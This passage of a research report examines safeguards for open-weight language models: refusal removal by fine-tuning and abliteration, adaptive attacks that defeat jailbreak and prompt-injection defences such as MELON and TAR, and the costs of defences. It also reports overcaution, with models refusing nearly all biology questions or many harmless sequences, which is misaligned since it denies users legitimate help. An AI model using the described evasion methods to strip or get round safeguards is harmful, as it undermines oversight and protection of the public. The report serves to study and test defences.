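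So filtering removes more knowledge from a larger model, but at every size tested so far, an attacker with the right data can restore it with little effort. The largest model tested had 6.9 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Casper and colleagues also warn that larger models may learn more from the few documents a filter misses.

### Removing the safeguards before release

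A developer can't know in advance how well filtering will work on its own model, but it can test this by attacking the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, using a method called malicious fine-tuning.

They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. Most research on tamper resistance assumes a much weaker attacker, often one who fine-tunes for only a few hundred steps.

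Wallace and colleagues first removed the refusals, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model lost little of its ability.

Next they tried to make the model more dangerous. For biology, they trained it to browse the web and to answer questions from specialist datasets, including one in which it had to find deliberate errors in laboratory instructions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, practice puzzles for breaking into software.

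They compared the biology version with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They compared the hacking version only with o3.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how in biology | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
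| Long answers about making biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

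The long-answer test shows why a developer shouldn't test only the version it plans to release. That version scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than the human experts.

Hacking improved very little. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals made no difference. Most of its failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools. An attacker could make up for some of this by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts might be practical against a copy of the software on the attacker's own machine, but they would be conspicuous on someone else's network.

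The study also tested data filtering, with disappointing results. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology sources. It had not halved the biology data for the closed model o4-mini. Yet once both models had lost their refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of filtering may depend heavily on how a developer does it. Halving a source is much weaker than removing it, because the model can still learn most of what the source repeats.

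### How the results affected the release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked about the release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to OpenAI's High level of capability, at which it could give a beginner meaningful help in making a known biological threat. An internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that an attacker could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI found that another open-weight model already matched or came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

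The result from Wallace and colleagues is much better evidence than a low rate of harmful answers from an unaltered model, but it doesn't establish the worst case. They had little training data, used simple tools, and didn't restore the biology documents that had been filtered out. The result also covers only attack methods available in August 2025.

### The safety gap

Few developers can spend as much on such a test as OpenAI. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software for a cheaper one. It estimates

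effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions that the model gets right, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. Data filtering lowers accuracy, and refusal training lowers compliance. The safety gap is accuracy times compliance after someone removes the safeguards, minus the same product before.

Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals from Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used abliteration or fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, though fine-tuning was the only method they could use on the largest model. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while some altered ones complied with 95%. Removing refusals hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest to 85% for the largest.

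Suppose removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% at both sizes. The gap is 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the smallest model and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the largest. Larger models have a wider gap mainly because they contain more knowledge, and Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in the Qwen-2.5 family. A developer that tests only the model with its refusals intact would miss this growth, because the original models' scores stayed low at most sizes.

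A model can have a small gap and still be unsafe. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model complied with far more dangerous requests than the others before anyone altered it, which narrows its gap without making it safer. Low scores are also misleading, because a model that knows nothing would get 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. For a release decision, the capability that remains after removal matters more than the gap.

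### Judging a release by what is already available

OpenAI's second question is about marginal risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as the difference in risk from a chosen baseline. If an attacker can already download an equally useful model, keeping a new one private prevents very little harm and deprives honest users of its benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning but finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what people can already use.

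The answer depends heavily on the baseline. For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, which they used as an upper limit on what attackers could get by jailbreaking o3. No attacker could download that version, so the comparison may make gpt-oss look safer than it was. But they did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that companies have no common baseline and compare their models with their competitors' models.

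The choice of test also affects whether a model seems to advance what open-weight models can do. Amazon's figures for Ergo show this, although they measure useful skills rather than dangerous ones. On Amazon's own programming tasks, Ergo scored 65.4% and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the next best open-weight model, scored 58.6%. On a set of scientific computing tasks, Ergo scored 21.3% and Kimi scored 35.7%.

A new model can also increase risk without scoring higher than existing models. If it matches Kimi K3's scores but runs on a single computer instead of 18 or more data-center chips, many more people can misuse it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how easy gpt-oss was to run or fine-tune compared with other models.

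### How small steps add up

Suppose that models become seriously dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and the best open-weight model scores 50. Every developer follows the rule that a new model may score at most 3 points more than the best one already available. If *B* is the starting score and each release adds ε, the best available model after *n* releases scores

*B* + *n*ε

With *B* at 50 and ε at 3, the tenth release reaches 80, even though every developer has followed the rule and added only 3 points. Measurement noise makes this worse. Some of the tests on gpt-oss had margins of error of several points, so a developer could honestly report a 3-point increase as no increase.

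The rule also lets the least careful developer decide for everyone. Once one company releases a model that scores 70 without testing it, the others can release models that score 73.

Wallace and colleagues warn of this kind of series and recommend considering absolute risk as well. In the example, that means refusing to release any model that scores near 80, however high the others score. A developer could also measure every release against a baseline that stays fixed for several years, so that small steps add up to a visible total. But if a model above the absolute limit is already public, a developer that holds back its own loses users and may prevent little harm, though it would still avoid making the next step easier to justify.

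*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that the best models were within five points of the estimate for human experts. When open-weight models are that close to the best closed model and to human experts, showing that a new one is no better than what already exists may soon offer little reassurance.

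### Tests published in 2026

In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that the developers of the Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek models had tested them for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed. Some developers have since published such tests. For example, before releasing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines tested versions it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests (see the first section).

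The developers of a Swiss open model did something similar. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), they abliterated each release candidate and tested both versions on weapons, other dual-use subjects, disinformation and child sexual abuse. They ran the tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian as a language with less training data. A security company and two Swiss government bodies also got early access. One of those bodies, the Spiez laboratory, evaluated the model's help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The head of safety then recommended whether to release the model.

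Abliteration is a much weaker attack than OpenAI's. It shows what a model will do once it stops refusing, but not what an attacker with specialist data and a large budget could teach it. For a model well behind the best open-weight ones, testing with abliteration is probably enough, since a well-funded attacker would start from a better model.

The stronger test matters most for the models at the top of Amazon's comparison. For one of them, GLM-5.3, Anthropic published results for a version without safeguards, but only after outsiders had access. A test that comes after the weights are public can warn people who need to defend themselves, but it can't affect the decision to release.

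## What does guarding against the wrong attacker cost?

A defence can make a model less capable, make it refuse more harmless requests, and use more computing power. Those drawbacks may be acceptable if the defence stops attackers. If it guards against someone who can't reach the model, or who can easily remove the defence, honest users bear the drawbacks for little benefit. Some tamper-resistant training has destroyed much of the knowledge in small open-weight models, while the best filters on API-served models now have only small drawbacks on average.

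### How researchers measure the costs

Researchers measure how much knowledge or skill a model loses to a defence by testing it with and without that defence, often on MMLU or the harder MMLU-Pro.

Over-refusal is harder to measure because the result depends heavily on the prompts. XSTest consists of harmless prompts that sound alarming. A similar prompt for the sourdough model might ask which bread to buy for a picnic. Other tests use ordinary instructions or real conversations, most of which are unrelated to any forbidden subject. A defence that does badly on XSTest may therefore bother few ordinary users.

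A developer pays only once for the computation used in training. A filter adds computation to every exchange, so researchers usually report its cost as a percentage of the cost of running the model.

The table gives the main results. Hu and colleagues tested adversarial training, Hossain and colleagues tested three tamper-resistance methods on MMLU-Pro, and Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM on MMLU and ordinary instructions. The classifier figures come from Anthropic.

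| Defence | Model | Measure | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous adversarial training | Llama3-8B | Alarming but harmless prompts answered | 66% | 46% |
| Continuous adversarial training | Llama3-8B | MMLU | 63.8% | 63.7% |
| Continuous adversarial training | Qwen2.5-14B | Alarming but harmless prompts answered | 75% | 54% |
| Continuous adversarial training | Qwen2.5-14B | MMLU | 78.9% | 78.7% |
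| TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro | 45% | 18% |
| CTRL or T-Vaccine | Two Llama-3-8B models | MMLU-Pro | 38–46% | 7–9% |
| TAR | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 68.0% | 47.4% |
| SEAM | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 68.0% | 63.0% |
| TAR | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ordinary instructions refused | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| SEAM | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ordinary instructions refused | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Real conversations refused | Baseline | 0.38 points higher |
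| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Computation | Baseline | 23.7% higher |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Real queries refused by the filter | None | 0.05% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | Claude Opus 4.0 | Computation | Baseline | About 1% higher |

### Models that know as much but refuse more

Adversarial training hardly changed Llama3-8B's MMLU score, but it lowered the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model answered by 20 percentage points. A developer who checked only MMLU would miss this drop. Latent adversarial training had a similar effect, with 44% of the harmless prompts answered. On Qwen2.5-14B, the MixAT method lowered the share answered from 75% to 39%.

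A likely reason is that harmless requests can lie close to harmful ones, so training a model to refuse everything near a harmful request may also teach it to refuse harmless ones. Hu and colleagues found that increasing the number of harmful training prompts didn't make this worse. Compliance on XSTest stayed at about 40% whether they used one generated prompt per harmful behaviour or 16.

Circuit breaking, one defence in the comparison, seemed to have no such drawback, as the model answered 67% of the prompts. But its training data included XSTest, so that score is weak evidence of how the model would treat new prompts.

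Kuo and colleagues found much lower refusal rates on ordinary instructions, though a defended model's 2.4% was still 24 times the undefended model's rate. They probably missed some refusals because they searched for set phrases such as "I cannot". Their own defence against abliteration, ART, had a larger effect on a small Gemma model, raising refusals of harmless instructions from none to 11% when used alone. Adding it to TAR lowered them from 13.5% to 5%, so the two defences' effects on refusals are not additive.

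### Models that lose knowledge

The TAR model's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 45% to 18%, partly because of how it formatted its answers. The test asks for a letter, but the model gave none in 22% of its answers, typically writing out one of the options instead. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 of the 27 lost points to this. When they had a language model regrade the answers, the score rose only to 24%, which would put the loss from formatting at 6 points. By either estimate, at least 70% of the drop came from wrong answers.

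Other tests of TAR also found a loss. Kuo and colleagues measured a drop of about 21 points on MMLU, and TAR's developers reported a drop of about 13 points.

CTRL and T-Vaccine left two Llama models with scores no better than random guessing, but this loss may not be inherent to either method. The CTRL model kept repeating an answer from the worked examples in the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data produced the same fault, so Hossain and colleagues suspect the data or the training settings. T-Vaccine's developers measured usefulness only after further fine-tuning for a particular task, so they may not have intended people to use the model before that step.

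SEAM lost 5 points on MMLU. Its ROUGE-L score, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, fell only from 31.6 to 31.3, while TAR's fell to 28.9.

### What filters cost in practice

Sharma and colleagues measured over-refusal on 5,000 real conversations, so an increase of 0.38 percentage points means about 19 more refusals, which is a small number to base an estimate on. This filter covered only chemical weapons, and the increase was more noticeable on harmless chemistry questions. A similar filter covering the wider set of weapons from their earlier contest wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic.

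Cunningham and colleagues tested a newer filter for a month on real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would have refused 0.05% of them, and some of those may have been harmful. Most of the drop from 0.38% probably didn't come from the new design, because their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%.

The new design reduced computation by far more. A single classifier that read the prompt and answer together used 50% more computation than the earlier design. Sending only suspicious exchanges to a second, larger classifier reduced computation to 28% of the earlier design's, and starting with a probe reduced it to 3.5%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to computation.

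Other monitoring can require more computing power. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running language models, notes that OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model for misaligned behaviour and describes the computing power required as significant.

### A low average can hide a high cost

A refusal rate averaged over all traffic is a poor measure of how often a model refuses the people who work closest to a forbidden subject. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed blocked requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95% of sessions never triggered this fallback. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis,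 saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and better filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task.

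In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. People can now ask about their lab results, but the filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional biology research.

Some over-refusal buys very little protection. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which three Claude models screened biological sequences, some of them from toxins.

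| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet, and the difference could be due to chance, but Opus refused less than a fifth as many harmless sequences. Sonnet's users had harmless requests refused more because the model was poor at distinguishing them from toxins than because refusing them improved safety.

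### When a defence pays for itself

A defence is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes in lost help and extra computation:

*s* · *H* > *r* · *N* · *v* + *C*

*H* is the harm misuse would cause without the defence, and *s* is the share of that harm the defence prevents. *N* is the number of harmless requests, *r* is the extra share of them the model refuses, and *v* is the value of an answer compared with the user's next best option. *C* is the cost of the extra computation.

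All the dollar amounts in this example are invented. Suppose a model receives 100 million harmless requests a year. Each answer is worth $0.10 to the user and costs $0.01 to produce. Attackers also get 1,000 harmful answers, which cause an average of $500 of harm each, or $500,000 in total. Any defence that is still in place prevents 60% of this harm, or $300,000.

The first three rows of the table are for an API-served model. The refusal training makes the model refuse an extra 1% of harmless requests, and the classifiers increase refusals and computation by the amounts Anthropic measured. The last row is for an open-weight model with the same refusal training, assuming that 95% of the harm comes from copies without the defence and 80% of harmless requests go to copies that still have it.

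| Release and defence | Harm prevented | Harmless help lost | Extra computation | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API, refusal training | $300,000 | $100,000 | None per request | $200,000 |
| API, 2025 classifiers | $300,000 | $38,000 | $237,000 | $25,000 |
| API, 2026 classifiers | $300,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $285,000 |
| Open weights, refusal training | $15,000 | $80,000 | None per request | −$65,000 |

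The same training that gained $200,000 behind an API loses $65,000 with open weights, because most attackers use copies with the training removed while most honest users still use unaltered ones. The training would break even only if at least 27% of the harm came through unaltered copies. That is possible if most misuse is casual, but thousands of altered models are free to download.

Lost capability is usually worse than over-refusal, because it affects every answer. If a defence made each answer worth 10% less, users would lose $1 million. That is twice the total harm in the example, so the defence would be a net loss even if it stopped every attacker.

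The result also depends heavily on the worst case. A one in 10,000 chance that the model contributes to a $100 billion disaster would add $10 million to the expected harm, and preventing 60% of that would justify refusing 60% of all harmless requests. This is roughly Anthropic's argument for blocking biology at launch, and it seems reasonable for a model that attackers can reach only through an API. For open weights, the refusal training would be worthwhile if just 1.3% of that added harm came through unaltered copies. But anyone capable of causing such a disaster could almost certainly download an altered copy, so the actual share may be even lower than 1.3%.

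### Who pays under each kind of release

The provider of an API-served model pays for the filters' computation, though it may pass this on in its prices. Users face over-refusal, but the provider can reduce it after release, as Anthropic did, and can exempt people it trusts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows that the company still releases one model with two levels of safeguards and now also has a verification programme for life scientists. Using TAR on an API-served model would not be justified, since it would make the model less knowledgeable for every customer in order to hinder an attacker who doesn't have the weights.

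The developer of an open-weight model can't fix the copies people already have, so honest users who keep the official version face over-refusal for as long as they use it. Some will switch to an altered copy. The SEAM model's ROUGE-L score rose from 31.3 to 35.1 after abliteration, so the altered copy may follow instructions slightly better. Over-refusal can therefore increase demand for altered models, and the people who make them for honest users also supply attackers.

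Abliteration removes refusals but doesn't restore lost knowledge. The TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU before abliteration and 48.4% after, so the attacker also gets a weaker model. This offers some protection, but a developer could get much the same effect by releasing a smaller model, which would be cheaper to run. An attacker can also choose a different open-weight model that never lost the knowledge.

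Data filtering removes knowledge more selectively, and in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments it required little extra computation and caused little loss of general ability. It also makes the model less useful to honest virologists, but an attacker has to do more than remove the refusals.

### Defences that cost less

Some tamper-resistance methods don't damage the model. CRL left Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score at about 45% and gave some protection against benign fine-tuning that accidentally weakens refusals. This protection can be worth having even though an attacker could get around it, because people who fine-tune a model for honest work aren't trying to remove its safeguards.

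Better settings can also reduce the loss of capability. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences on three models, and the loss was smaller than with the default settings in five of the six cases. For Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it fell from 14 points to 8. The tuned defences still failed against a determined attacker, but tuned Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a short fine-tuning run in which only 2% of the data was harmful. An honest user could easily have such a dataset without knowing it.

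Developers can also adjust adversarial training. Hu and colleagues varied how strongly training penalised changes to the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations. With settings that kept XSTest compliance close to the original model's, their method still matched earlier kinds of adversarial training in resisting diffusion prompts. A developer can therefore avoid most of the over-refusal by accepting less protection.

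### Do larger models lose less?

The drawbacks of filters are the best established, because Anthropic measured them on real traffic to large models. However, these are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and they cover only a few kinds of weapons. The heavy burden on biologists who used Fable 5 is also clear, since both Anthropic and outside testers reported it.

The evidence on training comes from much smaller models. Hu and colleagues tested two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and several kinds of adversarial training increased over-refusal in both, so the effect is probably real. The larger model lost as much compliance as the smaller one. Three research groups, all using Llama models with 8 billion parameters, found that TAR reduces a model's knowledge.

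TAR seems to do less damage as models grow. In tests by Kuo and colleagues, it lowered the ROUGE-L score by 6.1 points on a model with 1 billion parameters, 3.7 on one with 3 billion and 2.7 on one with 8 billion. The share of ordinary instructions refused fell from 5.4% to 2.4% over the same range. SEAM showed no such trend, with refusal rates of 2.1%, 1.3% and 2.6%. Three sizes are too few to predict what either method would do to a model with trillions of parameters.

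## When does a robustness result give false assurance?

A developer who relies on a robustness test usually reasons like this:

1. The defence withstood attacker A.
2. Attacker A is at least as strong as the attackers the model will face.
3. Therefore the defence will hold after release.

A robustness result can give false assurance because the testers ran the attack badly or only once, or because they missed something a real attacker would find. Both problems are common. The second can happen even when testers have more access than a real attacker, because they may still not know where to look.

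### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

Testers of image classifiers usually attack by following the gradient, so a defence that makes the gradient useless can look robust when it isn't. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for this problem in nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference.

The bread classifier from earlier shows how it happens. With weights (1, 4), it gives the photograph with measurements (1.0, 0.2) a score of 1.8. An attacker who may change each measurement by up to 0.4 can lower them to (0.6, −0.2). This reduces the score to −0.2, so the classifier no longer answers "bread".

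Suppose the developer adds a step that rounds each measurement to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to a measurement now has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it never changes the input. The tester reports that the classifier withstood the attack, but (0.6, −0.2) still fools it because rounding doesn't change those numbers. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if that step weren't there.

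Athalye and colleagues used this idea on defences whose gradients were missing or wrong. Other defences altered each image at random, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random alterations. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The adapted attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits each defence's developers had set. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients. Under attack, it kept 47% accuracy on small colour photographs, about what they had reported.

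Athalye and colleagues also listed checks for whether an attack is working properly. An attacker who has the weights should do at least as well as one who can only send queries. Allowing larger changes to the image should raise the success rate, and with no limit the attack should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole image. If an attack fails one of these checks, it is probably faulty, and its failure to break the defence is little evidence that the defence works.

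### Running the same attack again

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports similar problems with two defences against fine-tuning, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise is meant to turn a model's internal representation of harmful text into random noise.

Researchers who examined failed attacks on TAR found enormous gradients in the first few training steps. They suspect that the resulting jumps in the weights damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Routine methods for stabilizing early training largely fixed this problem, and the model then recovered most of its knowledge related to biological weapons.

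Some attacks needed even less adaptation. RepNoise's developers tested their defense with an attack that always used the training examples in the same order, so repeating it would have given the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

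They also repeated three attacks on TAR. In the original tests, two of the attacks had left the model's accuracy on biology questions at the level of random guessing, and one had raised it to about 45%. In the repeated tests, the best of five runs exceeded 60% for each attack.

If an attack works on one run in five, a tester who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing the defence hold. An attacker who tries it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If 100 independent attempts with prompts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), which is enough for a patient attacker.

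The way testers ask questions can also hide a model's knowledge. An early version of TAR scored no better than guessing on multiple-choice biology questions. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it got more than 45% right before any attack. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Averages can hide a failure too. The early TAR paper reported a mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which trained on the same dataset with different settings. Only two of the 28 used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and LoRA got past the defence in the developers' own tests. Those two attacks made up 7% of the average, but an attacker who learned that LoRA worked would use it every time.

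### Claimed and measured resistance

Casper and colleagues found a wide gap between what developers report and what outsiders measure, but the two figures are in different units. Developers report thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while outsiders measure several hundred training steps, although Hossain and colleagues' summary gives both in steps.

A training step usually uses several examples. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take about 313 steps, so some of the apparent gap may come from comparing steps with examples.

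TAR's claimed resistance and the attacks on it are both measured in training steps, and the original claim was well above what the attacks needed. Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed that TAR resisted as many as 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues restored most of the model's knowledge within 1,000, and Rosati and colleagues later needed only 66 to 126 at most of the learning rates they tried. The final version of Tamirisa and colleagues' paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

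The developers were not necessarily careless, since they tested far more attacks than most and added some that had broken earlier versions. But a developer has to show that no attack works, and an outsider can refute that by finding a single one that does. A developer also has less reason to keep looking once the defence seems to hold.

### When the attacker can respond to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions a third party hides in something the model reads, such as an email. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically tested against a fixed list of old attacks, or an automated attack that used little compute and wasn't adapted to the defence.

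The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, attackers' success rate rose from 2% on a standard list to 96% with the new attacks. CircuitBreaker, which did fairly well in some of Xu and colleagues' tests of prompt attacks, failed on every request in a standard set. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an earlier failure of CircuitBreaker, in which two researchers also reached a 100% success rate after making three changes to an attack on embeddings that the defence's developers had used.

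Another defence, MELON, shows how much the attacker's knowledge can matter. It runs the model a second time without the user's request and checks whether the model still takes the same actions, which would suggest that hidden instructions caused them. An automated attack with no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. With a full description of the defence, the attack produced text that had different effects in the two runs, and succeeded 95% of the time.

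These results show that the defences fail against a capable attacker, but not how much effort an attack would take. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed a large computing budget. They also gave their automated attack the confidence scores of the filters it targeted. Someone attacking an API-served model would probably see only that a request had failed, and might lose the account after a few failures. A provider that relies on bans therefore needs to know how many attempts failed before each success, as well as whether the attack eventually worked.

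### Why more access can find less

Testing only against an attacker who has the weights can miss attacks that work through an API. An attacker with the weights can do everything an API user can, so this testing would be enough if testers could find the worst possible attack at each level of access. But they find only the attacks their search covers, and a search that uses gradients may never try the prompts a person would type.

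GCG, for example, uses 500 steps of 512 queries each in its standard settings, or 256,000 queries, to find one 20-token suffix. Each query contains the original request with a different ending. A person who wants a recipe from the sourdough model can change the request itself, perhaps by asking for a letter from a baker to a new apprentice, and might succeed on the third try.

Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On selected tasks, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time despite limited feedback. One person would presumably do worse than the group, but a popular model has far more than 500 users.

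Training against an attacker with more access has the same limitation, which is why models trained against perturbed embeddings could still fail on ordinary-sounding prompts. A provider that has trained against a "white-box attacker" should still have people try to jailbreak the model by hand.

### The right access and too small a budget

Hossain and colleagues measured how much a robustness result can depend on the attacker's budget. They allowed a weak attacker at most 64 steps of fine-tuning on data that was 2% harmful. For each of three undefended models, they searched 40 combinations of settings for the strongest attack within those limits. They then tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, to resist that attack, and searched again for the best weak and full-strength attacks on the defended models.

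In the weak-attack result from the previous section, tuned Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. The reductions on other models were smaller. Booster cut Llama-3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.41, and TAR cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, every combination of model and defence scored at least 0.82.

Both attackers had the weights, so a report that gave only the level of access would make the two tests look the same. If each step used 16 examples, the weak attacker would train on about 1,000 examples, only 20 of them harmful. Someone who has downloaded a model has no reason to include the 980 harmless ones. A customer might include them to hide the harmful examples from a provider's screening, and an honest user might train on such a mix by accident. The score of 0.07 is useful evidence about those two users, but it is almost no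 evidence about someone who wants to publish an uncensored copy.

### False claims and narrow ones

Some of these results were false even for the attacks they were meant to cover. The image defences failed against perturbations within the size limits their developers had chosen, and the early version of TAR failed against fine-tuning, the only kind of attack it was meant to resist. Better testing could have revealed both problems before publication.

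Other results are true but apply to a more limited attacker than readers may assume. Adversarial training protects image classifiers against small perturbations, and Booster protects Qwen3-8B against a short, mostly harmless fine-tuning run. Tamirisa and colleagues stated that they considered only fine-tuning attacks, but they called their safeguards "tamper-resistant", so a reader who knows only the title could easily expect the model to withstand abliteration. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning alone is an incomplete notion of tamper resistance.

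Qi and colleagues suggest that developers describe defences the way testing laboratories rate safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. That might be enough for a shop where a guard comes by every ten minutes, but not for an empty house. A monitored API is more like the shop, and a model with public weights is more like the house.

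A true robustness result gives false assurance when a reader applies it to an attacker the test didn't cover. More testing won't prevent this mistake, so the developer has to state the result's limits next to the claim, where someone deciding on a release will see them.

### What narrow tests are good for

Narrow tests have advantages for research. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* suggests, for example, giving a model a secret key to hide and testing whether an attack can extract it. Nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful, because the attacker either has the key or doesn't. Researchers can also choose a task they know an attack could accomplish, so a failed attack suggests that its search method was poor.

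Precise limits also make a claim easier to refute. The developers of the image defences had specified exactly how large a change the attacker could make, so Athalye and colleagues could show that the defences failed within that limit. If the developers had claimed only that their classifiers resisted "realistic" attacks, they could have dismissed each new attack as unrealistic.

A narrow test can also help identify causes. Hossain and colleagues kept the weak attack fixed while varying the defences' settings, so they could tell which settings helped.

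A robustness result can mislead if developers design defences to pass the test. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating automated attacks as targets, and report that defences that stop nearly all attacks on public lists are often among the easiest to break with new ones. It seems best to use narrow tests to choose between defences and explain why they work, then test the chosen defence against attackers who can do whatever the planned release would allow.

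### What a result must state

To support a decision about release, a result needs to state at least five things.

| What to state | Details | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Queries, fine-tuning or weights, and whether the attacker saw a filter's scores | Readers apply a result about prompts to a model with public weights |
| Budget | Money, working time, number of attempts, repeated runs and settings tried | A short search makes a weak defence look strong |
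| Adaptation | What the attacker knew about the defence and how they changed the attack to suit it | Old attacks fail, but new ones would succeed |
| Capability retained | General ability before the defence, after it and after the attack | A defence gets credit for making the model useless, or an attack does |
| Tester | Who chose and ran the attacks, and on which copy of the model | Readers mistake a developer's own check for an independent one |

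Training steps alone are a poor measure of budget, because thousands of them can take little compute. Good training data may be harder to get, so testers should also report what data they had.

Testers should also measure harm and capability throughout an attack, as *TamperTest* does for fine-tuning. Suppose a model is harmful and still capable after 200 steps, but can barely write a sentence after 1,000. Testers who measure only at the end would conclude that the attack had ruined the model, but a real attacker would keep the copy from step 200.

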